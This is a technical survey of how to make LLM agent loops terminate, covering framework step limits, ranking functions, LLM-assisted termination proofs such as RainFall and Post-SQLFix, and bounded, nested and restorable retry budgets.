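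The relation between super-steps and model calls also depends on how the developer has set up the agent. Code that runs before or after each model call can add super-steps of its own. If b such pieces of code run around every model call and a others run once per run, the reply's formula for the largest number of model calls under a limit of L is

(L − a) / (b + 2), rounded down.

With a step limit of L = 50 and no extra code, the agent gets 25 model calls. Adding one piece of code at the start of the run and one before each model call reduces this to ⌊49/3⌋ = 16, so a developer could cut an agent's allowance by about a third just by adding logging.

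For tokens, seconds and money, the counter rises by a different amount at each step. The proof still works if every step uses at least some fixed positive amount. For example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens that uses at least 500 per step can take at most 200 steps. Without a minimum, the proof fails. A $5 limit, for instance, never takes effect if a developer runs the model on their own hardware and the controller records its price as zero.

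An agent can also slightly exceed a limit in dollars, because the controller can count the cost of a reply only after it arrives. Anthropic warns that spending can exceed the cap by the price of one response, plus whatever any subagents spend before they stop. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a stricter design that enforces the limit during an attempt and holds back a reserve so that the agent can still write a handoff note. Agents can overrun time limits too. The reply in nirgi's thread includes code for a 30-second deadline that the controller checks before each model call. This check would not interrupt a tool that hangs, so the agent also needs a tool timeout.

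### Defaults in current frameworks

The lowest default limit is 10 turns, in the TypeScript version of OpenAI's *Running agents*. Google's *Runtime Configuration* lists a default of 500 model calls for its Agent Development Kit. LangGraph has the highest default, 10,007 super-steps, which allow about 5,000 model calls. Anthropic's SDK has no default limit.

| Framework | Documentation as of | Default limit | What happens at the limit |
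|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK (TypeScript) | May 2026 | 10 turns | The controller throws an error |
| Google Agent Development Kit | 13 November 2026 | 500 model calls | The controller throws an exception |
| LangGraph | 24 November 2026 | 10,007 super-steps | The controller raises an error |
| Claude Agent SDK | 22 November 2026 | None; developers can set a maximum in turns or dollars | The controller returns a result with an error label |

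Anthropic considers an unlimited loop fine for a well-defined task but warns that it can run long on a request such as "improve this codebase". Anthropic recommends a budget for agents in production.

LangGraph's default step limit used to be much lower. A tutorial from Machine Learning Plus gives it as 25. In the faulty graph in LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, node a always leads to node b and b always leads back to a. Suppose a makes a model call for one cent each time it runs and b is free. Under the old limit, a runs 13 times and costs 13 cents, while under the current one it runs 5,004 times and costs about $50. Both limits prevent an infinite loop, as LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* says, but a developer is much more likely to notice the $50 bill.

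In Google's kit, a maximum of 0 or a negative number means no limit, whereas in Liu's calculus a bound of 0 means that the agent takes no steps. Someone who carries a 0 over from Liu's convention to Google's could therefore switch the limit off while trying to forbid looping. Google's limit also does not apply to live two-way voice and video sessions, and Google tells developers to build their own safeguards for these. Such sessions normally have a time limit (15 minutes for audio on one of the two platforms), but compressing the conversation history removes it, so a voice agent with compression switched on can run with no limit on steps or time.

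CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents with assigned roles, has a field named max_iter for the same purpose. Microsoft's Agent Framework has had a component called Harness since July 2026. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, Harness limits the tool-calling iterations within one request. It can also call the agent again if an evaluator does not accept the result, with an optional limit on the number of further calls. A developer needs both limits to bound the total. For example, with 40 iterations per request and five further calls, the agent can take up to 6 × 40 = 240 iterations.

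An error at the step limit ends the run unless the surrounding program catches it. LangGraph can save its state after each super-step, and the reply in nirgi's thread treats the error as a pause, showing how to catch it and resume from the last saved point with a higher limit. A person can choose to allow more steps once, but if a program does so automatically every time, the limit no longer guarantees that the run will end. OpenAI's Python SDK instead lets the developer supply a function that returns a prepared answer at the limit, such as a request to narrow the question.

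It is also easy to set the limit one turn too low, because Anthropic's SDK counts the final message as a turn. The test-fixing agent from the first section therefore needs a limit of at least four. With a limit of three, it would repair the code and all the tests would pass, but the controller would then return an error instead of a final report.

### Depth limits

A limit on the depth of nested calls can allow many more steps than its value. Liu's proof relies on the body calling its copy at most once per unfolding, but the typing rule for fixₙ permits a body that calls it twice, for instance by passing the result of one call to another. There can then be 1 unfolding with a bound of 1, 1 + 2 = 3 with a bound of 2, 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 with a bound of 3, and 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 with a bound of 20. The loop still ends, but at one cent per unfolding, a bound of 20 could lead to a cost of over $10,000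 instead of the theorem's maximum of 20 cents.

The number of turns grows in the same way when agents start subagents. Suppose a main agent starts four subagents, each of those starts four more, and so on for three levels below the main agent. That makes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 agents. If each has its own limit of 20 turns, together they can take 85 × 20 = 1,700 turns, even though no single agent exceeds its limit. This total assumes a cap of four subagents per agent. If each agent can instead start one subagent per turn, the same three levels can produce 1 + 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,421 agents and 168,420 turns.

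Whether a depth limit also limits the number of steps can depend on code that the model writes. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, the agent writes programs that can call the agent again. If each program makes one such call to continue the work, every step goes one level deeper, so a depth limit would act as a step limit. But a program can also call an agent on every item in a list. The paper gives an example that summarises a long document this way, one chunk at a time. A document of 1,000 chunks would need 1,000 agent calls at a single level.

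The remedy is one counter for the whole group. Each step adds one to it, and no agent may take a step once it reaches n, so the group takes at most n steps however the agents divide the work. If agents run in parallel, the controller has to check and increase the counter in one indivisible operation. Otherwise two agents could both read 29 and both take the 30th step. The Claude Agent SDK has a similar shared limit on spending, which includes what subagents spend. Once the total reaches the cap, the SDK blocks new subagents and stops those still running in the background.

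### Choosing the number

A low limit cuts off runs that would have succeeded, while a high one lets a looping agent take more steps before it stops. If an agent gives its final answer with probability 1/10 at each step, a limit of 30 cuts off 4.2% of runs and a limit of 60 cuts off only 0.2%. Raising the limit from 30 to 60 doubles the longest possible run but increases the average only from 9.6 steps to just under 10, since most runs end long before either limit.

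So a generous limit wastes little money as long as few runs are loops. Suppose that 98% of runs behave like this agent and 2% would never end, that a step costs one cent, and that a completed booking is worth $1. Another step is then worth paying for if it has more than a 1% chance of completing the task. After 10 steps, a run that is still going has a 9.4% chance of finishing at the next one. This chance falls as the run continues, because the run is increasingly likely to be a loop. It is 1.08% after 57 steps and 0.98% after 58, so the best limit is 58. If a booking were worth $10, the best limit would rise only to 81.

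Real agents won't follow this formula exactly, because hard tasks take longer than easy ones and a run that has lasted 50 steps may have a hard task. Developers can instead use records of how long their own successful runs took, but these records don't show whether runs stopped by the limit would have succeeded. If 5% of runs hit a limit of 30, developers need a trial with a much higher limit to find out how many of them would have succeeded at step 35.

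In Liu's tests, three agents stopped well short of their limits. A research agent with a limit of 20 rounds made 15 of a possible 40 calls, and two other agents made 8 of 20 and 3 of 10. However, three small demonstrations are too few to base a limit on.

The best limit also varies with the task. Bernstein, an agent tool, calculates a turn limit for each task from its complexity, the speed of the model and the time allowed, according to *Explicit max_turns on task create*. Users can override this limit with their own. The counter proof still applies as long as the controller sets the limit before the run starts and doesn't raise it later.

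The reply in nirgi's thread recommends using several limits together. Its example allows 15 model calls and 60 tool calls, numbers a developer would choose to suit the product, and sets LangGraph's own limit at 200 super-steps. An agent that works too long reaches one of the lower limits and ends cleanly. A run reaches the super-step limit only if a bug keeps the graph running without using up the allowed model or tool calls.

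## Ranking functions

A ranking function is a quantity computed from the agent's state that falls at every step and cannot fall for ever, so the run must end. The simplest example is the number of steps left under a step limit, which falls regardless of what the steps achieve. Other ranking functions can tie the end of a run to the task, for instance to the number of flights the agent has yet to check.

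### Why a falling quantity forces a stop

An order on a set is well-founded if the set contains no infinite decreasing sequence. The natural numbers have this property, because a sequence that starts at 7 can fall at most seven times. The integers and the positive fractions lack it, since 7, 6, 5, … can continue below zero and 1, 1/2, 1/4, … can keep halving forever. If money were infinitely divisible, an agent that spent half its remaining budget at each step would never run out.

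A ranking function f gives every state the agent can reach a value in a well-founded set, its rank, and every possible step must lead to a state of lower rank. The proof that such an agent stops takes three lines:

1. Suppose that the agent has an infinite run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, …
2. Every step lowers the rank, so f(s₀) > f(s₁) > f(s₂) > … is an infinite decreasing sequence.
3. A well-founded set contains no such sequence, so the infinite run cannot exist.

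If the ranks are natural numbers, the proof also gives a bound: a run from s₀ has at most f(s₀) steps.

Alan Turing presented this method in June 1949 at a conference in Cambridge, in a three-page paper that Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, reproduces. Turing's example computes n! using only additions, in two nested loops. The programmer should help the checker, Turing wrote, by naming a quantity that decreases continually and vanishes when the machine stops. For the factorial routine, Turing offered

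2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k,

where r counts the rounds of the outer loop, s counts those of the inner loop and k is a small number that marks the position in the program. When the outer loop advances, r rises by one. The middle term then rises by 2⁴⁰ and k rises from 1 to 5, but the first term falls by 2⁸⁰, so the total still falls. These weights suit a machine with 40-bit words, which is what Turing had in mind according to Wiedijk, in *A large routine*.

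Turing added that the quantity can also serve as an upper bound on the running time, though here the bound is very loose. For n = 10 the quantity starts at about 10²⁵, but the routine performs 45 additions.

The general method comes from Floyd's *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967), which credits the underlying ideas to Perlis and Gorn. Floyd attaches an expression to every connection in a program's flowchart and requires each command to lower its value. This proves that whole runs terminate by checking one command at a time. The obvious expression is the number of steps left, or an upper bound on it. Floyd remarks that other well-founded orders are often more convenient and may sometimes be necessary.

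### Lexicographic order

The most common alternative orders pairs of numbers the way a dictionary orders words. The pair (a, b) is greater than (c, d) if a > c, or if a = c and b > d. So (2, 7) is less than (3, 5), even though 7 is greater than 5.

This order on pairs of natural numbers is well-founded. In a decreasing sequence of pairs, the first number never rises, so it can fall only finitely many times. Once the first number stops falling, the second must fall at every step, which it can also do only finitely many times.

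In *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a short loop that needs this idea. While x is positive, the program subtracts y from x and then adds one to y. If y starts negative, x grows at first. Their ranking function is a pair of numbers. The first is 1 − y while y is at most 0, and 0 after that. The second is x.

| Rounds completed | x | y | Pair | (y − 1)² + 2x |
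|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −2 | (3, 5) | 19 |
| 1 | 7 | −1 | (2, 7) | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | (1, 8) | 17 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | (0, 8) | 16 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | (0, 7) | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | (0, 5) | 14 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | (0, 2) | 13 |
| 7 | −2 | 5 | The loop ends | |

The second number rises from 5 to 8 in the first two rounds, but the pair falls in every round.

No expression of the form ax + by + c can replace the pair. One round lowers such an expression by ay − b. If a is not 0, some value of y makes this amount zero or negative. If a is 0, b must be negative for the expression to decrease, and the expression then drops below zero once y is large enough, even though x may still be positive.

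The last column shows that a single number can prove the loop terminates if it is not a linear function of x and y. *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* (Medley and Manolios, 2026) uses this quadratic for the same loop with the sign of y reversed. It falls by exactly one per round, so the loop runs for at most 19 rounds from this start. The pair (3, 5) gives no such limit because it doesn't show how far x will rise before it falls. However, a programmer can find the pair by thinking about what the loop does, whereas finding the quadratic takes some ingenuity.

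### What changes for an agent

In that loop, the code alone determines the next values of x and y. In an agent, the next state also depends on the model's reply, and the rank has to fall for every reply the model could give, including one that a hostile web page has prompted. Nobody can prove that about a language model. (A rank that falls only on average supports a weaker guarantee, termination with probability one.)

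The controller therefore has to ensure that every action lowers the rank. The model can propose any action, but the controller first works out what state the action would lead to, computes the rank of that state and carries out the action only if that rank is lower than the current one.

A rejected proposal leaves the rank unchanged, so a model that repeats the same bad proposal could keep the loop running forever. The controller therefore also needs a retry budget to limit rejected proposals, since the rank limits only accepted steps.

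### A worked case: repairing database queries

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an agent loop of this kind in *Post-SQLFix*. Language models can translate plain-English questions into SQL database queries, but the queries often contain errors. The usual remedy is to run the query and show the model the database's error message, which tends to be vague and to cover only one error at a time. The model may then fix one error and reintroduce another.

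Post-SQLFix replaces the error message with an analyser, an ordinary program that checks a query against a list of rules without running it. One rule requires every column to exist in one of the tables the query uses, for example, and another forbids one aggregate function (such as a maximum or a count) inside another. The rank μ of a query is the number of violations the analyser finds. The loop works as follows:

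1. If the current query has no violations, the controller returns it.
2. Otherwise, the model receives the query, the violations and a list of permitted repairs, and proposes a new query.
3. The controller accepts the proposal only if it has fewer violations than the current query, brings back none that an earlier repair removed, and leaves alone every part of the query that the permitted repairs don't cover.
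4. After an acceptance, the new query becomes the current one and the loop goes back to 1. After a rejection, the model gets the reasons and tries again, up to k_max times for the same query. If all of these tries fail, the controller returns the current query as it is.

Guo and colleagues prove that the loop makes at most μ × k_max model calls, where μ is the rank of the original query. Each acceptance lowers the rank by at least one, so there are at most μ acceptances. The model works only on queries with at least one violation and gets at most k_max tries on each. Equivalently, the numbers of violations and remaining tries form a lexicographic pair that decreases at every call. The bound holds however the model behaves, provided each model call and analyser run ends.

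With 5 violations and 3 tries, the maximum is 5 × 3 = 15 calls. The model reaches this maximum only if it removes one violation at a time and needs all three tries for each. If its first three proposals fail, the loop ends after three calls with all five violations remaining. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that the loop halts, not that it repairs the violations, as Guo and colleagues state in their definition.

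A fixed limit of 15 calls would also stop the loop, but the rank adjusts the limit to the query, so a query with a single violation gets 3 calls instead of 15. The rank also ends the loop early when the model makes no progress.

In one case, a query about trading cards takes the maximum of a count, which breaks the rule on aggregates, so its rank is 1. The model's first proposal removes the original tables without replacing them, and the controller rejects it. The second restructures the query properly but uses a YEAR function that this database lacks. The analyser finds two violations, so the controller rejects this proposal too. The third uses a function the database has, and the rank falls to 0. The repair took three of the five calls that the actual setting, k_max = 5, allowed for a query of rank 1.

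A query with a lower rank isn't necessarily better. In another example, the user wants the district for order 33333. The model repairs a reference to a missing table but drops the condition that selects this order, so the new query would return the district of every account. The new query breaks none of the rules, and a check of the violation count alone would have accepted it. The controller rejects it only because the permitted repairs do not cover that condition.

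### What the experiments found

Guo and colleagues tested the loop on BIRD, a set of 1,534 questions about 11 databases. In one comparison, the TA-SQL pipeline used a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write the queries, and the same model then tried to repair them.

| | No repair | Database error messages | Post-SQLFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries that still fail to run | 306 | 72 | 16 |
| Correct answers | 45.9% | 51.3% | 52.9% |
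| Average repair rounds | | 2.81 | 1.18 |
| Average tokens per query | | 2,409 | 1,679 |

With repair, 290 more queries ran than without it, but only about 107 more gave the right answer, since a query can satisfy every rule without answering the question asked.

The retry budget ran out only 9 times across 308 repaired queries, and the controller then stopped the loop. The controller also intercepted up to 77 proposals that broke one of its conditions. Most repairs took one or two rounds, so the worst-case bound is far above the typical number of rounds.

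The acceptance check accounts for only a small part of the improvement. When Guo and colleagues removed it, 25 queries failed, compared with 16 for the full system. When they removed the component that works out the permitted repairs, 52 failed. Precise guidance to the model therefore did the most to get queries running, although the proof that the loop ends depends on the check. Only 7 queries failed when they replaced the 7-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter one from the same family.

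### Candidate ranks for the booking agent

The booking agent has no analyser to count its errors, so a designer has to find another quantity to use as the ranking function. The number of open subtasks does not work, even though the job is done when it reaches zero. It rises as soon as Plan_Trip calls Search_Flights, and the model can keep adding subtasks faster than it finishes them.

The numbers of open tasks at each level can serve as a ranking function even when the total grows. Suppose the controller gives each task a level from 1 to 3, and each step removes one task, which the model may replace with any finite number of tasks at lower levels. The rank lists the number of open tasks at levels 3, 2 and 1, in that order. One task at level 3 gives (1, 0, 0). If the model splits it into five tasks at level 2, the rank becomes (0, 5, 0), and if it then splits one of those into seven at level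 1, the rank becomes (0, 4, 7). The total has grown from 1 to 5 to 11, but the rank has decreased in lexicographic order at each step. The controller only has to refuse any new task whose level is not lower than that of the task it replaces.

The number of untried flights is a valid ranking function if the list is fixed. For example, the controller could run one search at the start, store the 12 flights it returns and let the model pick one to check at each step. The controller itself crosses off each checked flight and rejects requests for flights not on the list. The rank starts at 12 and falls by one with each check. If the model gets three tries per check to name a valid flight, the agent makes at most 12 × 3 = 36 model calls. Steps that check no flight, such as another look at the calendar, would invalidate the termination proof unless they also used up a try. A second search that added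 flights to the list would also invalidate it, because the rank could then rise.

A model's own estimate of progress does not work as a ranking function. The estimate can stay at 90% for a thousand steps, or go from 90% to 95% to 97.5%, halving the remainder each time. If the controller required whole percentages and ended the run when the figure failed to rise, the run would end after at most 101 reports. But the reports would then act as a step counter and would not be evidence of progress.

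A computed measure of progress has the same problem if nothing forces it to fall. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* concerns a loop that revises a draft and measures how far each draft is from the previous one. The paper bases its proof of termination on the round counter alone, rather than on these distances shrinking. It does not guarantee that they shrink, and treats whether they do as an empirical question.

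### When one number bounds every run

A ranking function with natural-number values bounds the number of steps a run can take from each starting state. If each step has only finitely many possible outcomes and every run from a given state ends, then some number bounds the length of all those runs. As sketched in the first section, this follows from König's lemma, a theorem about infinite trees that Dénes Kőnig published in 1927.

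All possible runs from the starting state form a tree. The root is the starting state, and each state has one branch for every possible outcome of the next step. A run is a path down from the root.

1. Suppose that no number bounds the length of the runs. The tree then contains paths of every length, so it has infinitely many nodes.
2. The root has finitely many branches, and infinitely many nodes lie below them. So at least one branch has infinitely many nodes below it. Follow that branch.
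3. The node at its end is in the same position as the root, so the argument applies again, and again after that.
4. The path that results never ends. It is an infinite run, which contradicts the assumption that every run ends.

If an agent always stops and each step has finitely many outcomes, the tree of its possible runs is finite, and the longest path in the tree bounds the number of steps. Such an agent also has a ranking function with natural-number values, even if nobody has found it. One such function assigns each state the length of the longest run that can start from it, where "state" includes everything that can affect what happens next. Every step lowers this number by at least one.

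The proof gives no way to compute the bound in practice. With replies of up to 1,000 tokens, each step has a finite number of outcomes, but far too many for anyone to draw the tree.

The argument fails if a step can have infinitely many outcomes. In the countdown version of the booking agent from the first section, the user can name any number of steps, so the root has a branch for each number. Every run still ends, but no single number bounds the length of all runs. The starting state therefore can't have a natural number as its rank. For example, a rank of 1,000 would be too low if the user answered 5,000.

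Ordinal numbers solve this by continuing the count past the natural numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω, is greater than every natural number, and the ordinals are still well-founded. A decreasing sequence that starts at ω must drop to a natural number at its first step, and from there it can fall only finitely many times. The booking agent's rank starts at ω, drops to 5,000 when the user answers and then counts down. If the agent may ask the user twice, its rank starts at ω·2. A pair (a, b) in lexicographic order corresponds to the ordinal ω·a + b, so the pairs and triples above are ordinal ranks in another notation. Turing also gave an ordinal for the pure mathematician, (n − r)ω² + (r − s)ω + k, which Leroy points out amounts to the lexicographic order on the triple (n − r, r − s, k).

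Real controllers cap the length of every input, which makes the number of outcomes finite again. If the user's answer can have at most 20 digits, fewer than 10²⁰ steps will follow. That bound is too large to be useful in practice, and the proof with ω is just as valid and simpler to write.

Assumptions about the outside world can also remove the bound. For example, an agent might check a fare every hour until it drops below $500, and its designer might assume that it will eventually drop. Every run that fits this assumption ends, but there is no limit on how many checks a run can take. Although each check has only two outcomes, König's lemma doesn't apply, because the tree of possible runs still contains the infinite path that the assumption excludes, on which the fare stays high.

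### Finding ranking functions automatically

Finding a ranking function by hand takes skill, and programs that search for one usually try a fixed set of templates, such as linear expressions. In two studies from 2026, a language model proposes the function and a separate program checks it, so the proof's reliability depends on the checker, not the model.

RainFall, a tool by Li and colleagues, gives the model a C program with four marked gaps. The model fills them with code that computes the rank before and after each loop iteration, and with assertions that the rank falls, that it stays above its lower limit, and that the loop ends when the rank is no longer above that limit. RainFall then checks that the model left the original program unchanged, that the assertions cover every condition the proof needs, and that they hold in all possible runs. If a check fails, RainFall gives the model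 the reason and lets it try again, with at most six queries in total.

The loop with x and y shows why all three are necessary. In one example, the model changes "subtract y from x" to "subtract 1 from x" and then gives x as the ranking function, which is correct only for the altered program. In another, it omits the requirement that x decrease once y is positive, so a loop that never ends would satisfy the same assertions.

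Li and colleagues tested RainFall with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 358 C programs, all of which terminate. They also ran PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category of the 2026 SV-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools.

| Tool | Programs proved, of 358 |
|---|---|
| UAutomizer (no language model) | 283 |
| PROTON 2.1 | 311 |
| LOOPY (language model without feedback on errors) | 314 |
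| RainFall | 333 |
| RainFall and PROTON 2.1 together | 346 |

RainFall proved 302 of the programs with the first query and 31 more with the feedback. It failed on nine programs in a subset of 170. In at least three of those nine cases, the model had found a correct ranking function, but the checker needed longer than its 60-second limit to confirm it.

Medley and Manolios worked with ACL2s, a theorem prover that accepts a function only once it has been proved to terminate. One of their hardest examples takes two numbers a and b and, as long as a is positive and less than b, triples a and doubles b. Both numbers grow, but the ratio b/a shrinks by a third each time. The prover's built-in analysis failed on this example, but the open model gpt-oss-120b found the rank 3b/a, rounded down, in two of twenty attempts. Starting from a = 1 and b = 10, this rank falls from 30 to 20, 13, 8, 5 and 3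 before the function stops.

The model did worse when Medley and Manolios joined pairs of functions into one, with a switch that selects which of them runs. Adding the two ranks gives a valid rank for the combined function, but the model often failed to do this, even when the prompt explained how the combination worked. So they had the prover split each function into its separate loops and asked the model only for the rank of each loop. This solved 39% more problems than the model alone and more than three times as many as the built-in analysis.

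On hard problems, the model also sometimes got stuck in a loop. It proposed a formula with the constant 3121, noted that it failed, then tried 3122, 3123 and so on until it had filled its context window. Each attempt was different, but the only quantity that decreased was the space left in the context window.

Asking a model for a verdict without a proof is easier, but SV-COMP deducts 32 points for a wrong "terminates" and awards only 2 for a correct one. Sultan and colleagues scored the 2025 models they tested by these rules, counting an answer only if there was no disagreement among ten samples. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have placed second and third in the 2025 competition, behind an earlier version of PROTON. Scores fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs with several threads. This matters for agents because many controllers run tools or subagents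 in parallel.

None of these studies tested agent controllers, but the same methods apply to the code that decides whether a controller continues. The C programs in these benchmarks can call a function that returns an arbitrary value, and a call to it can replace each read of the model's reply. A loop that continues while the reply contains a tool call then has no ranking function, because the arbitrary value could be a tool call every time. If the loop also requires the step counter to be below 30, the rank is 30 minus the counter, which the termination analyzers can easily find.

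The repair loop of Post-SQLFix simplifies in the same way. Its analyser and related checks run to roughly 10,000 lines of code, and no one can verify its model. But the controller accepts a proposal only if it lowers the violation count. To prove termination, one can replace the model and the analyser with a function that returns any natural number, and assume only that each call ends. One then has to check only the few lines that compare the old and new counts and limit the number of tries.

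## Bounded retries

A retry budget limits a failed operation to a fixed number of further attempts. It ends a single operation for the same reason that a step limit ends a run. But an agent performs many operations, and a late failure can force it to redo earlier work. When operations are nested, their attempt limits multiply. If the controller keeps restoring budgets during a run, the run may never end.

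### From one operation to a sequence

If the controller allows m attempts at Search_Flights and each attempt ends, the search ends after at most m attempts. A limit of b retries allows m = b + 1 attempts, because the first attempt is not a retry. Some settings limit attempts, and others limit retries. In AWS's *Retry behavior*, which documents the toolkits for Amazon's cloud services, a maximum of 3 means one request and two retries.

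When operations run in sequence, their retry budgets add up. *Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025) describes a code-generation workflow in which the output of every step must pass a check. The controller allows a fixed number of attempts per step and resets the counter to 0 when a step passes. Resetting a counter can invalidate a termination proof, but this workflow still terminates because it has a finite number of steps and never returns to one that has passed. With ten steps and three attempts each, it makes at most 30 attempts.

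### Nested retries multiply

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of a handbook on running large services, gives an example with three layers of software above a database, each making up to four attempts per request. Each attempt by the top layer can trigger four by the middle layer, and each of those can trigger four by the bottom layer, so a single user action can send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the database. Three operations run in sequence, with up to four attempts each, would make at most 12.

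The booking agent could easily have three such layers: the network library, the code of the search tool, and the controller that runs the tool. If the airline's server is down, one tool call can send 64 requests. If the model repeats the search after receiving the error, it adds a fourth layer, limited only by the number of steps. With 30 steps and one tool call per step, the agent can send 30 × 64 = 1,920 requests without any layer exceeding its limit.

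Nesting retries also magnifies counting mistakes. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes five layers with "three retries" each, which multiply the load on a database by 243. That is 3⁵, which corresponds to three attempts per layer. Three retries after a first attempt would make four attempts per layer and multiply the load by 4⁵, or 1,024.

For operations that use few resources, Amazon normally retries at only one layer, which would cut the 64 requests per tool call in the booking example to four. But retrying at the top layer may repeat work that lower layers had already completed.

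A shared deadline limits the time instead. If the top layer allows 30 seconds and has used 7, it passes a deadline of 23 seconds to the layer below, which does the same. Without a shared deadline, 64 attempts of 10 seconds each could take more than ten minutes.

Some quotas limit retries without bounding their total. Google suggests a cap such as 60 retries per minute for a whole process, which an agent could use up every minute indefinitely. The newest retry rules for AWS SDKs, which users currently have to switch on, give each client 500 retry tokens. A retry after a transient error uses 14, so about 35 consecutive failed retries exhaust the quota, but successful requests refill it. The quota protects a struggling service from extra traffic, while a separate maximum of three attempts ensures that each request ends.

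### Which failures are worth retrying

Retrying a failed request makes sense only if something may have changed. AWS toolkits retry after transient errors, such as a dropped connection, with a random wait of up to 50 milliseconds. If the service rejected the request because it is receiving too many, the first wait is up to a second. The maximum wait doubles with each retry, up to 20 seconds. The toolkits return errors such as "access denied" to the calling program without retrying, because the same request would fail again.

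Transient errors are not always easy to tell from permanent ones. Amazon notes that a request can fail and then succeed a moment later because new data takes time to spread between servers. A record missing from one server may not have arrived there yet.

Agents have another option, because the model can change the request.

| What happens to the booking agent | Would the same request succeed later? | Sensible response |
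|---|---|---|
| The airline's server times out | Probably | Wait briefly and repeat it |
| The model asks for flights on 31 June | No | Return the error so that the model can correct the date |
| The user's card has expired | No | Stop and ask the user |
| The cheapest fare is $540 | Only if prices change | Treat it as a result, not a failure |

The same error can justify a retry in one case and stopping the run in another. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a check on the agent's work that fails because it cannot read a file. If the agent wrote the file, it should get the error message and another attempt. If the file is the check's own reference data, which the agent may not change, no attempt can help and the run should stop. The developer lists the protected files before the run, and the controller uses this list to tell the two cases apart. Before they adopted this rule, 24 of their checks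 treated faulty work by the agent as a fault in the check itself, so an agent that produced malformed data lost its remaining attempts.

A failure can also be permanent for one model and not for another. Thompson asked small open models to write a cache, a standard programming exercise, and returned the error messages after each failure. With up to three retries, a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model raised its success rate from 48% to 98%. The 1.3-billion-parameter version never succeeded, with or without retries. The smaller model averaged 3.94 retries against a limit of 3, so Thompson must have counted retries differently in the experiment than in the published algorithm, which stops after three failures.

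Misclassifying a failure does not affect termination. If the controller treats a permanent failure as transient, it wastes at most m − 1 attempts.

Repeating a purchase is riskier than repeating a search. As Amazon points out, an operation that timed out may still have taken effect. Book_Flight may have bought the ticket before the connection dropped, so three attempts could buy three tickets. The usual protection is to make the operation idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. For example, the tool can send the same booking identifier with every attempt, and the airline can ignore requests with an identifier it has already processed.

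### A fixed plan

Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, applies retry budgets to a whole plan. In this design, called Graph Harness, a planner first arranges the tasks as nodes in a directed acyclic graph, whose arrows show which tasks must finish before others can start. "Acyclic" means that no path along the arrows returns to its starting node. The booking agent's plan could be a chain of five nodes: Check_Calendar, Search_Flights, Choose_Flight, Book_Flight and Send_Itinerary.

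The graph does not change while the agent carries out the plan. Every node v has a timeout τ_v and a retry budget b_v. Each node ends up as executed, failed, cancelled or skipped, and it never leaves that final state. The proof that the plan ends runs roughly as follows:

1. As long as some node is unfinished, at least one node can make progress. Because the graph has no cycles, there is always an unfinished node that is not waiting for another unfinished node.
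2. Node v runs at most b_v + 1 times, for at most τ_v each time.
3. The plan has finitely many nodes and none of them reopens, so eventually all are finished.

The total running time is at most Σ τ_v(b_v + 1), summed over all nodes v, where τ_v is the timeout for each attempt and b_v is the maximum number of retries. For five nodes, each with a two-minute timeout and two retries, the limit is 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 minutes. Wei adds a separate term for nodes that wait for a person, which also have a time limit. The formula omits pauses between attempts, so a controller that waits before retrying needs another term.

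Wei's proof sketch mistakenly limits the number of state changes per node to six, the number of non-final states. Each retry takes a node from "pending" through "ready", "running" and "failed, retryable" back to "pending", which is four changes, so a node with two retries can make 4 + 4 + 3 = 11. Counting attempts instead, as in step 2, avoids this problem, and the time bound still holds. Wei also claims termination only "with probability 1", although the argument uses no probabilities and covers every run.

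Graph Harness is a design proposal, and Wei reports neither an implementation nor experiments.

When retries don't help, the controller can change the node's settings, which Wei calls a patch, and as a last resort it can request a new plan. It must try these remedies in order. The interface rejects a patch for a node that the controller has not yet retried, so a search for 31 June has to fail twice before the controller can change the date. The time bound covers only one plan, so bounding the whole run also requires a limit on the number of plans. Otherwise, an agent could keep requesting new ones forever. Four plans of at most 30 minutes each would take at most two hours, plus planning time.

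### Reopening finished work

Suppose that Book_Flight fails because the chosen fare has gone. The sensible response is to search again, but Graph Harness cannot reopen Search_Flights within the same plan. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow this and call it repair. In their design, node v has m_v attempts, and a gate (a check that the agent cannot alter) decides whether an attempt succeeded. The developer also declares which failures can reopen which earlier nodes, and sets a limit R on the number of repairs in the whole run. The controller works like this:

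1. It runs each node whose predecessors have succeeded, with up to m_v attempts, until no further node can start.
2. If every node has succeeded or was not needed, the run ends.
3. If a failed node has a declared repair and the run has made fewer than R repairs, the controller records a new repair. It reopens the earlier node and everything that depends on it, restores their attempts and goes back to 1.
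4. Otherwise, the run ends with the task unfinished.

The controller has to restore the attempts because Book_Flight would otherwise have none left after the new search. The total number of attempts left can therefore rise, so that number alone is not a ranking function.

Bhardwaj and colleagues instead use a pair of numbers, the repairs left and the attempts left across all nodes. Each attempt lowers the second number and leaves the first unchanged. A repair may raise the second number but lowers the first, which never rises. The pair therefore falls in lexicographic order at every attempt and every repair, so there can be only finitely many of both. Starting a node changes neither number, but each node starts at most once between repairs, so the number of starts is also finite.

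Here is a run of the five-node plan with three attempts per node and R = 2. Book_Flight can reopen Search_Flights.

| Event | Attempts made | Repairs left, attempts left |
|---|---|---|
| The run begins | 0 | (2, 15) |
| Check_Calendar, Search_Flights and Choose_Flight succeed at once | 3 | (2, 12) |
| Book_Flight fails three times | 3 | (2, 9) |
| A repair reopens Search_Flights and the three nodes after it | 0 | (1, 14) |
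| Search_Flights and Choose_Flight succeed, and Book_Flight fails three times | 5 | (1, 9) |
| Another repair reopens the same four nodes | 0 | (0, 14) |
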